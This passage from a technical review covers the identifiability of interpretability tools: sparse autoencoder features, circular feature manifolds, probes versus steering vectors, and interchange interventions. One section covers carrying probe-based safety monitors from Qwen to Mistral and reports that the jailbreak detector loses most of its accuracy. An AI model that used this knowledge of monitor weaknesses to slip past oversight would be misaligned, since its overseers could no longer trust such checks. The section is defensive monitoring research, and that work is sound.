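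- The strengths within each combination vary in every direction.

Unlike Peng and colleagues' first theorem, this one doesn't require every combination to occur, so its conditions on the data hold for coloured shapes of varying strength.

Nelson and colleagues also designed SAEs to meet the conditions better. One version allows negative activations, penalizes overlap between directions, and uses an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. The table compares it with an ordinary TopK SAE. The artificial data come from 4,096 known directions, and the real activations come from Pythia 160M. In the table, overlap is the fraction of latents active in either run that are active in both, averaged over inputs.

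| SAE | Data | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | artificial | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Redesigned | artificial | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| TopK | Pythia | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Redesigned | Pythia | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means two TopK SAEs with 40 active latents each agree on about 23 of them. On artificial data, the redesigned SAE finds almost the same solution every time. On Pythia, it has lower reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE but is slightly less repeatable.

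Nelson and colleagues blame the training process, which may fail to find the best solution. But the remaining error on Pythia is about 15% of the activations' squared length, so the theorem's first condition isn't close to holding. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums of fixed directions. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Other theorems make stronger assumptions about the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE fully and uniquely recovers the true features when they are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes a particular statistical model of the activations and proves that a training method which adjusts the encoder's biases recovers every feature. This result is useful because most uniqueness theorems don't establish whether training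 will find the unique dictionary.

### Features with more than one dimension

All of these theorems assume that a feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argues that some features need several. It calls a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together, and *irreducible* if no such split exists. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while breeds of dog would never be active together.

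A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other, whichever perpendicular axes are chosen. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if one coordinate is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8. Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and plotting the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around circles.

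When data lie on a circle, the circle's plane is identifiable, but sparsity doesn't determine directions within it. Suppose the points are spread evenly around the circle, and eight evenly spaced latents represent them, with one active at a time. The average squared error is about 5% of the squared radius, and rotating all eight latents together doesn't change it. If two latents can be active at once, four latents at right angles reconstruct every point exactly, however the set is rotated. The uniqueness theorems don't apply because four directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

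Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this explains much of the instability between seeds. In Llama 3.1 8B, they studied concepts such as temperature, colour and age, whose activations lie along curved, low-dimensional shapes called *manifolds*. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. For example, moving the activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" gradually changed the model's predictions.

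An SAE could represent a manifold with a few latents that together span its subspace, or with many latents that each cover a small part of it. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized sparse decoder uses the few-latent form if the error is low, some group of *k* latents spans the manifold's *k*-dimensional subspace, and no two latents have a cosine similarity of 1/(2*k* − 1) or more. For a circle in a plane, the limit is 1/3. The eight latents above exceed this limit, since neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The theorem guarantees only that the latents span the right subspace.

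Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, and none used the compact form. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions. Among the latents representing years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. They did not compare SAEs trained with different seeds, so their explanation of instability is inferred from this geometry. Gerasimov and colleagues found reproducible subspaces that are consistent with the explanation, though these were too large to be individual circles.

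Peng and colleagues reply that a curved shape doesn't rule out atoms. They took twelve month-related latents from their largest Gemini SAE and reproduced the curved arrangement of the 366 dates of the year using only the latents' activations, not their directions. A circle can therefore arise from one-dimensional features that are active on overlapping ranges of dates.

The circle alone doesn't settle the dispute, but comparing dictionaries trained with different random seeds could help. If the twelve latents are atoms, every run should find the same twelve, whereas if they are tiles on a continuous circle, their positions should shift from run to run. Temperature or hue would be a better test than months, because the calendar itself has sharp boundaries.

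If concepts do fill subspaces, researchers need a way to find which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping latents by similar direction worked poorly, because latents that cover different parts of a manifold can point in very different directions. Grouping them by how often they are active together, including pairs that are rarely active together, worked better. This method recovered the known manifolds for temperature and colour and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still describe it as a workaround, since many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct.

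### Symmetries in the data

Symmetries of the inputs create another ambiguity. If someone rotates a photograph by 90 degrees, it shows the same objects, but the network's activation usually changes. An ordinary SAE may then learn a separate latent for the same object in each orientation. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, propose that the strengths should stay the same while the directions change by a fixed rule:

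$$f(gx) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)\,a_i$$

Here *g* is a transformation of the input, such as a rotation, and ρ(*g*) is a matrix that describes its effect on the activations. Each feature needs only one direction, and multiplying by the matrix gives the others. This resembles the rule for covariant quantities, except that the input changes rather than the coordinates.

Erdogan and Lucic train an SAE whose latents stay nearly the same when the input is rotated, and separately learn a matrix for how rotation changes the network's activations. For one small image network, the matrix explained 99% of the variance in the activations of rotated images, compared with 18% under the assumption that rotation has no effect. For a model of blood cells, the figures were 88% and 78%.

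On artificial data with known features, SAEs that used a known symmetry of the data recovered the features better than ordinary SAEs when there were more features than dimensions, even though they reconstructed the activations less well. Their latents also gave more accurate classifications of galaxies and blood cells. Using a known symmetry can therefore bring an SAE closer to the right features, but the symmetry must be known in advance, which is easier for microscope images than for text.

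## Do probes and steering vectors pick out a unique direction?

Researchers who use a probe or a steering vector look for a single direction that goes with one concept, such as truthfulness, rather than learning thousands of directions at once. Even for one concept, the direction may not be unique, because reading the concept from the activations and changing it are different tasks that can require different directions.

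### Opposite rules

Suppose a change of coordinates turns every activation *h* into *Ah*, where *A* is an invertible matrix. A steering vector *v* is a displacement of the activation, so it changes in the same way. A probe's weights *w* have to change in the opposite way for the probe to give every input the same score:

$$h' = Ah, \qquad v' = Av, \qquad w' = A^{-T}w$$

Here $A^{-T}$ is the transpose of the inverse of *A*. The score *w*·*h* and the amount *w*·*v* by which steering with *v* raises it are then invariant, but the angle between two probes is not.

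For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, and they give the activation (3, 1) scores of 4 and 2. Stretching the second axis by a factor of 2 turns the activation into (3, 2) and the probes into (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The scores are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the probes is now (1 − 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6. Steering vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) would instead become (1, 2) and (1, −2), with a cosine of −0.6.

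An *inner product* is a rule for computing lengths and angles from coordinates, and the ordinary dot product is one of many. A claim that a network represents two concepts at right angles therefore has to specify an inner product. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model with absorbed gains, the dot product is a reasonable default, because the changes of coordinates that preserve the model's outputs also preserve angles. It isn't a reasonable default at the final layer or inside an attention head, where a change of coordinates can stretch the space, and so alter angles, without changing the outputs.

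*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* gives a practical example. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored attention keys based on the cosines between them. Stretching the keys and compensating in the queries leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it can change which keys KeyDiff discards.

The paper also proves that no rule converts probes into steering vectors consistently in all coordinate systems unless one first chooses an inner product. Because probes and steering vectors are both lists of *d* numbers, people often skip this choice and add a probe's weights directly to the activations. In the example above, they would add (1, 1) before the stretch and (1, 0.5) after it. The second vector is (1, 0.25) in the original units, so the same method produces a different intervention.

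### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed choosing an inner product based on meaning. They worked at the final layer, where the outputs determine the activations only up to an invertible linear map and so don't determine a unique inner product. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Under a *causal inner product*, the directions for every such pair of concepts are at right angles.

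At the final layer, every word in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" acts as a probe. Its dot product with the activation gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". To estimate a causal inner product, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that causally separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. For two probes *p* and *q*, they use

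$$\langle p, q\rangle = p^T C^{-1} q$$

where *C* is the covariance of the output vectors. This value is the same in all linear coordinates, because *C* changes along with the probes. The same matrix converts a probe *p* into a steering vector, $C^{-1}p$, which follows the steering rule.

They tested this on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, except for related ones such as different verb forms. Steering also worked. After "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The same vector didn't affect the choice between "king" and "King".

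The formula still involves choices. Requiring right angles leaves *d* numbers undetermined, and Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for setting them. They also count each word in the vocabulary once, but weighting words by how often people use them would give a different *C*. They don't address earlier layers.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) questions the evidence based on orthogonality. Using the code from a follow-up paper on categories and hierarchies, the paper found that joy and sadness also looked orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Nonsense categories made of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" looked orthogonal too, as did real categories when random vectors replaced the trained output vectors. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ amounts to whitening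 the output vectors, after which almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular.

Orthogonality under this inner product is therefore weak evidence that a model separates two concepts. The steering results don't depend on that evidence, but they cover only concepts that a pair of single words can express. As Golechha and colleagues point out, it isn't clear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy this way.

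In 2026, a group including all three of the original authors argued that no fixed inner product is enough. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure the distance between activations by how much the model's predictions differ, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch". Their alternative, *dual steering*, first converts the activation to the average output vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities:

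$$\phi(h) = \sum_y P(y \mid h)\,u_y$$

Here $u_y$ is the output vector of word *y*. Dual steering adds a multiple of the probe to φ(*h*) and then finds the activation that corresponds to the result. Output vectors and probes transform in the same way when the coordinates change, so the outcome doesn't depend on the coordinates. Dual steering provably reaches a chosen probe score with the smallest possible change in the predictions. In one example with Gemma-3-4B, dual steering with a probe for third-person verbs moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while adding the probe directly to the activation also raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to". The method applies directly only where activations determine probabilities in this way, as at the final layer.

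Training may still favour the ordinary dot product. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows in a simplified model that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal, even though the loss doesn't require it. Such angles would be evidence about how the network learned, not about the function it computes. Whether a linear probe works at all is more closely tied to the network's outputs. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "all-or-none" theorem under which, given certain conditions, a linear property holds in either all or none of the models that share an output distribution.

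### Different recipes, different directions

To find a direction for a concept, researchers usually collect two sets of activations, one with the concept and one without. The simplest method is to take the *difference of means*, Δμ. Another is the *Fisher discriminant*, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where Σ is the covariance within each set. *Logistic regression* chooses the weight vector *w* that makes the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on its squared length.

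A probe and a difference of means can give different directions even with unlimited data. Suppose the first coordinate contains the concept plus some noise, and the second contains the same noise alone. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers the concept exactly. But changing the concept changes only the first coordinate, so the difference of means is (1, 0). *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows terms from neuroimaging, calling the probe a *filter* and the difference of means a *pattern*.

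Stretching an axis also affects the two recipes differently. Let Δμ be (2, 2), with a variance of 1 on the first axis and 4 on the second. The Fisher discriminant is then (2, 0.5), about 31 degrees away from Δμ. Halving the second coordinate makes the variances equal, and both recipes then give (2, 1). The angle between the two directions therefore depends on the scaling of the axes, even when both recipes are applied correctly.

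The probe rule does not hold when a penalty is added. The penalty has an effect similar to adding a constant to each variance. With a constant of 1, the discriminant is (1, 0.4) in the original coordinates. In the new coordinates it is (1, 0.5), which is equivalent to (1, 0.25) in the original ones, so the two discriminants rank some inputs differently. The table shows the changes of coordinates under which each recipe gives an equivalent result.

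| Recipe | Produces | Follows its rule under |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | steering vector | any invertible linear map |
| Fisher discriminant | probe | any invertible linear map |
| Logistic regression, no penalty, classes overlap | probe | any invertible linear map |
| Logistic regression, no penalty, classes separable | probe | rotations, one scale for all axes |
| Logistic regression with penalty | probe | rotations |
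| The same, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation | probe | reordering, rescaling each axis |
| The same, after whitening | probe | any invertible linear map |

Removing the penalty doesn't stop a probe's direction from depending on the units when the probe can separate the training examples perfectly, which is common when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, as the penalty vanishes, logistic regression then tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and the width of a gap depends on the units.

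Whitening the activations also makes the difference of means and the Fisher discriminant coincide, but they differ again in the original coordinates. Converting the shared direction back with the rule for steering vectors gives $\Delta\mu$, while the rule for probes gives $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$.

### How far apart are they in real models?

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, such as "respond in JSON" against "respond in plain prose". They used three methods to predict from Llama-3.1-8B's activations which instruction the model would follow. The difference of means was right up to 81% of the time, logistic regression 92%, and a nearly unregularized Fisher discriminant 97%. The Fisher discriminant's direction had an average absolute cosine of 0.022 with the difference of means and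 0.296 with logistic regression. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01.

The Fisher discriminant was the best predictor but a poor steering vector. On four kinds of conflict, the unsteered model followed the developer in 13.2% of coherent responses, and steering with the Fisher discriminant raised this to only 15.6%. Steering with the average of four logistic probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. At a slightly lower steering strength, the averaged direction gave 39.5%, while the individual probes gave between 11% and 26%. The direction therefore depends on the training examples as well as the method used to find it.

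Sadeghi and Becker made a more systematic comparison, using a family of directions that runs from near the Fisher discriminant to the difference of means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large λ gives Δμ. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare steering vectors fairly, they adjusted the strength of each so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

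In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes had λ near the average variance per dimension, and the best steering vectors were closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of Δμ's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when the same kind of text was used for both probing and steering. The difference between the best probe and the best steering vector was more robust and appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

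These models' residual streams can't be stretched freely, so the differences don't come from an arbitrary choice of units. A simpler explanation, as in the noise example, is that a good probe uses correlations that steering doesn't need to change.

Sampling error adds to the disagreement. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits the topics in a data set into halves and fits a direction to each half. For English text in the small model E2B, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.86 when fitted by difference of means, but 0.52 when fitted by logistic regression. The figures were 0.71 and 0.30 for Hausa, and both were close to zero for Yoruba. The comparison used one penalty strength and didn't choose layers to suit the probes, so the gap between the methods could be smaller with other settings. One likely reason for the gap is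 that the difference of means uses only the two class averages, while logistic regression, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, optimizes its direction across all the training activations.

### Which probe families are independent of coordinates?

Lee and Kondor ask which families of probes treat all coordinate systems alike, rather than whether one probe is unique. If a researcher allows only certain kinds of probe, a change of coordinates can turn an allowed probe into a forbidden one. A property can then seem readable in one coordinate system and unreadable in another, although the information is the same.

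They consider *affine* changes, which combine an invertible linear map with a shift. They require that applying an affine change to the input of any function in the family gives another function in the family. They also require the family to be *shallow*, meaning that it consists of all combinations of a finite number of continuous functions. They prove that the only such families, apart from the one containing just zero, are the sets of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree 1 case.

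A one-dimensional example shows why other families fail. The quadratic polynomials are closed under shifts, because (*x* + *b*)² = *x*² + 2*bx* + *b*² is a combination of *x*², *x* and 1. Shifting ReLU(*x*) moves its kink, and no finite set of functions can produce kinks everywhere, so a shallow family can't contain ReLU and all its shifts. Sparse polynomials also fail, because rotating the axes turns *x*₁² into a mixture that includes *x*₁*x*₂. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates but kept a sparse probe's original list of 50 terms, it did far worse than predicting the average. A full quadratic probe, converted by the correct rule, gave the same scores to within 10⁻¹⁰.

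Probes of higher degree can detect relations that linear probes cannot. If two features *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1, no linear probe can detect whether they are equal, but the product *ab* is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ. Subject-verb agreement has this form. In three Pythia models, combining scores for the two words linearly gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, and a probe built on a single product gave 0.90 to 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

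The theorem is a good reason to prefer linear and polynomial probes at the final layer, where affine changes of coordinates are the right group to consider. It is a weaker reason at other layers. For instance, if only rotations preserve the outputs, a probe that measures the length of the activation is also independent of coordinates, and length isn't a polynomial. The theorem also doesn't select a particular probe within the family.

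### Moving safety monitors between models

Lee and Kondor also use probes to compare models whose activations have different dimensions. Given a bank of *k* probes, moving an activation in a direction perpendicular to all the probes' weight vectors changes no probe's score. The *probe-visible quotient* treats activations that differ only along such directions as the same. For example, with the probes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activations (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −3) both become (2, 1).

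If the probe banks of two models can produce exactly the same scores on every input, their quotients are the same space up to a unique linear map, even if the rest of their activations differ completely. Stretching either model's coordinates doesn't change this. We can therefore use the quotient to transfer a probe from one model to the other.

Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B. To transfer them to Mistral-7B, a model from another company, they ran unlabelled texts through both models and fitted a map between the quotients. The transfer used no labels for Mistral. The table gives the AUROC of five of the probes in Qwen and after the transfer to Mistral. The control is a model with random weights.

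| Monitor | Qwen-7B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

The monitors for sentiment and toxicity kept most of their accuracy. The jailbreaking monitor, which detects attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training, lost most of its advantage over chance.

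The quotient can transfer only what its probes cover. Lee and Kondor held out a probe for privacy violations and built the quotient from a bank of eight others. On Mistral, the held-out probe reached 0.68 through the quotient and 0.93 through a map between the full activations. They regard the lower figure as a useful warning that the bank doesn't cover the concept. But a developer could get that warning by directly computing how much of the probe lies within the bank's span, and still use the full map for the monitor.

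Steering vectors seem to transfer less well than probes. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their three models and used a different rule to transfer each kind of direction. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. The steering vectors, which were differences of means, kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine cases were inconclusive under the thresholds they had set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss.

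### Is the information in the activations or in the probe?

A probe can be independent of coordinates and still mislead, because a flexible probe may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and recommended probes with high selectivity.

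A probe's capacity and its dependence on coordinates are separate problems. A full quadratic probe passes Lee and Kondor's test for coordinate independence, but on subject–verb agreement it fitted the training examples almost perfectly and scored only 0.82 to 0.87 on new ones, lower than the simpler product probe. A linear probe with a weight penalty has little capacity, but stretching the axes changes its results.

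As a control, Balp-Straffon and colleagues shuffled the labels across examples, and the probe's accuracy fell to about 50%. This rules out some errors in the procedure, but it doesn't measure memorization as a control task does, because the shuffled label on one example doesn't help predict the next. Their more informative comparison was a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts, not the activations. It was right 80% of the time, so much of the probe's 97% accuracy could come from recognizing the kind of prompt.

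### Many steering vectors with the same effect

A steering vector might seem to avoid these doubts, because it demonstrably changes what the model does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this doesn't make it unique. For a small steering strength α, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J(x)\,v$$

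where the matrix *J*(*x*) describes how the scores for input *x* respond to small changes in the activation. If *J*(*x*) sends some vector *v*₀ to zero, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of *v*₀ works too, so infinitely many steering vectors would be equivalent.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a single such *v*₀ that works for every input. *J*(*x*) has a row for each word in the vocabulary, far more rows than the activation's few thousand dimensions, so it need not send any direction to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that the activations vary in about 60 out of 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B, but they didn't measure the rank of *J*(*x*), and a network can respond strongly to a push in a direction where its activations seldom vary. They used only 200 prompts, so the count couldn't have exceeded 200. The approximation's error also grows in proportion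 to α².

In their main test, they added a random unit vector perpendicular to *v* and used classifiers to score the outputs for five traits, such as formality and politeness. The scores hardly changed, differing on average by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. They also compared the difference of means with the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Vectors that point in largely opposite directions should have different effects, so the test may have been too insensitive to tell them apart.

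A direct comparison of the output scores doesn't support exact equivalence. If *J*(*x*) sent the perpendicular vector to zero, adding that vector would hardly have changed the scores. This time the perpendicular vector was as long as *v*. For formality in Qwen, steering with *v* moved the scores by 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 40.9. For truthfulness, the figures were 113 and 118.

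Venkatesh and Kurapath instead divide the effect of the perpendicular vector by the distance between the results of steering with *v* and with a random vector. They take ratios below 1 as evidence of equivalence. But switching from *v* to a random vector removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are unrelated and equally large, the combined distance is √2 times either one by Pythagoras' theorem, so an ordinary random direction would give a ratio of about 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, as expected if *v* moves the scores more than a random vector does.

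A weaker version of the claim holds without any assumption about *J*(*x*). If the only evidence is one number, such as the average formality of the outputs, then adding a small steering vector *v* changes it by *g*·*v* to first order, where *g* is the gradient of that number. Adding any vector perpendicular to *g* to *v* leaves this first-order change the same, and in *d* dimensions there are *d* − 1 independent directions perpendicular to *g*. Steering one trait successfully therefore cannot show that a vector is the only one that works, or that it represents the trait.

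Taking side effects into account can remove this freedom. For small pushes, exactly one vector raises formality by a given amount while changing the model's predictions on a chosen set of texts as little as possible, provided that a push in any direction changes those predictions at least slightly. That vector follows the steering rule under every linear change of coordinates, but it depends on the choice of texts, much as the causal inner product depends on the vocabulary.

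## Can interventions decide between rival sets of features?

If two researchers propose different features, each can change a network's activations along their own feature and see whether the output changes as predicted. The outputs could serve the same purpose as particle paths, which were used to find wrong vortex criteria because they don't depend on how anyone defines a vortex. But unlike following a particle, which doesn't disturb the flow, changing an activation can put a network into a state that no input would produce.

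### Exchanging part of an activation

In the theory of *causal abstraction*, a complicated system implements a simpler algorithm if, roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the system. To test this on a network, researchers run the network on a *base* input and a *source* input, replace part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation, and let the network finish its computation. The *interchange accuracy* is the share of these replacements after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

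The result can depend on the axes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that computes "*p* and *q*" for inputs of 0 or 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network's hidden layer only rotates the input (*p*, *q*) by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). An algorithm that stores *p* and *q* separately would output "true" if its *p* were replaced with the source's. Replacing *h*₁ with the source's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and seems not to implement the algorithm. But if we first rotate the hidden layer back, its first coordinate is *p*, and replacing that coordinate makes *h*₁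 + *h*₂ equal 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

*Distributed alignment search* looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher proposes an algorithm and chooses how many dimensions each variable gets. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation so that exchanges have the predicted effects as often as possible.

Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions on a small network that receives four items and classifies whether "*w* = *x*" and "*y* = *z*" are both true or both false. They found a subspace for each equality, with an interchange accuracy of 100%. They also got 100% on a language model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, using a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But this subspace split further into representations of the two words, so the perfect score didn't show that the model had already computed the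 relation between them.

### What an exchange can rule out

If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, an exchange has the form

$$\hat h = h_b + P(h_s - h_b)$$

where the matrix *P* keeps the part to exchange and removes the rest. A function-preserving change of coordinates *M* turns *P* into *MPM*⁻¹ and $\hat h$ into $M\hat h$, so the output is the same. If exchanging a subspace has no effect, nobody can rescue the proposed feature by writing it in another basis. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes the general result, that a causal abstraction carries over to a rewritten model.

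The search for *P* depends more on the choice of coordinates. A search over rotations considers only exchanges that leave everything perpendicular to the chosen subspace unchanged. Stretching the axes usually turns such an exchange into one outside the search. Rotations are therefore a natural choice for the residual stream with absorbed gains, but a search over the values in an attention head should include all invertible linear maps.

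A finding of no effect also holds only for the inputs and outputs tested. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, edited the background texture of photographs and weakened the response of 384 units in an image classifier by 10%. Weakening these units increased the background's average effect on one comparison between classes and reduced it on another. Another group of units did the opposite. The changes were tiny, at most 0.0004 in the score, but they show that whether a group of units strengthens or cancels an effect can depend on the output measured.

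### Effects through an unused path

A successful exchange is harder to interpret. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a small network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden neurons have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The output doesn't depend on *h*₁, and *h*₂ is always zero, so the signal passes through *h*₃.

If we now exchange the activations along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, just as if we had exchanged *h*₃. The two inputs produce different values of *h*₁, and the exchange uses that difference to change *h*₂, a *dormant* neuron that affects the output only if something activates it. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

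The same effect appeared in GPT-2 Small with sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with a phrase like "John gave something to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name through the residual stream, with little contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Alignment search nevertheless found a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the position. The table shows how much each exchange reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, with 100% meaning that the lead disappeared.

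| What they exchanged | Reduction in lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that three key later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations don't affect its output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on those dimensions, while the effect of the direction in the residual stream hardly depended on the part that doesn't affect the later heads. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

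Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these are facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They argue that the test of removing the ignored part would also reject *h*₃ in the small network, because what remains of *h*₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and using that vector in the exchange gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one has length 0.45. When it is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5, so *h*₃ passes. The suspect direction then passes too, because what remains of it lies along the same line. The small network therefore can't be used to show that the test works.

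Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty with this example: the hidden layer is linear, and in suitably rotated axes the suspect direction takes over the role of *h*₃. Calling one direction real and the other an illusion therefore depends on preferring the original neurons. They say that a similar change of axes in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with other components, and they defend the boundaries between components because heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs.

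The results of the exchanges in GPT-2 fit two explanations. The MLP may play no part in the task, or it may contain two subspaces that carry the name's position and normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues doubt that such exact cancellation is common. The experiment with random weights is stronger evidence for their view that the MLP plays no part, because it shows that this kind of effect can occur even when the MLP has learned nothing.

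Wu and colleagues also read the 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that a partial shift still matters, because several components may share the signal. On average, GPT-2 favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. Cutting the log-odds by 46.7% would reduce this to about 6 to 1, which is a large shift even though it rarely changes the answer.

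Both groups found a strong direction for name position in the residual stream after layer 8. When Wu and colleagues looked for it in the outputs of individual attention heads in that layer, interchange accuracy was 0% for every head. The accuracy rose only when they combined heads, so a component that has no effect alone may still carry part of a variable.

### How flexible may the map be?

A network might store a variable along a curve instead of in a flat subspace, so one could allow alignment maps to bend the space as well as rotate it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. They assume the following:

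- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input, and an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. After an exchange, the map can send the new combination of values to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The match then results from information about the network built into the map rather than from a variable that the network computes.

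The experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. On the task with two equalities, a flexible map reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% in a network with random weights. On the task with two names, flexible maps were almost perfect for untrained Pythia models, and they also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. But accuracy was low when the test used names that hadn't appeared in training.

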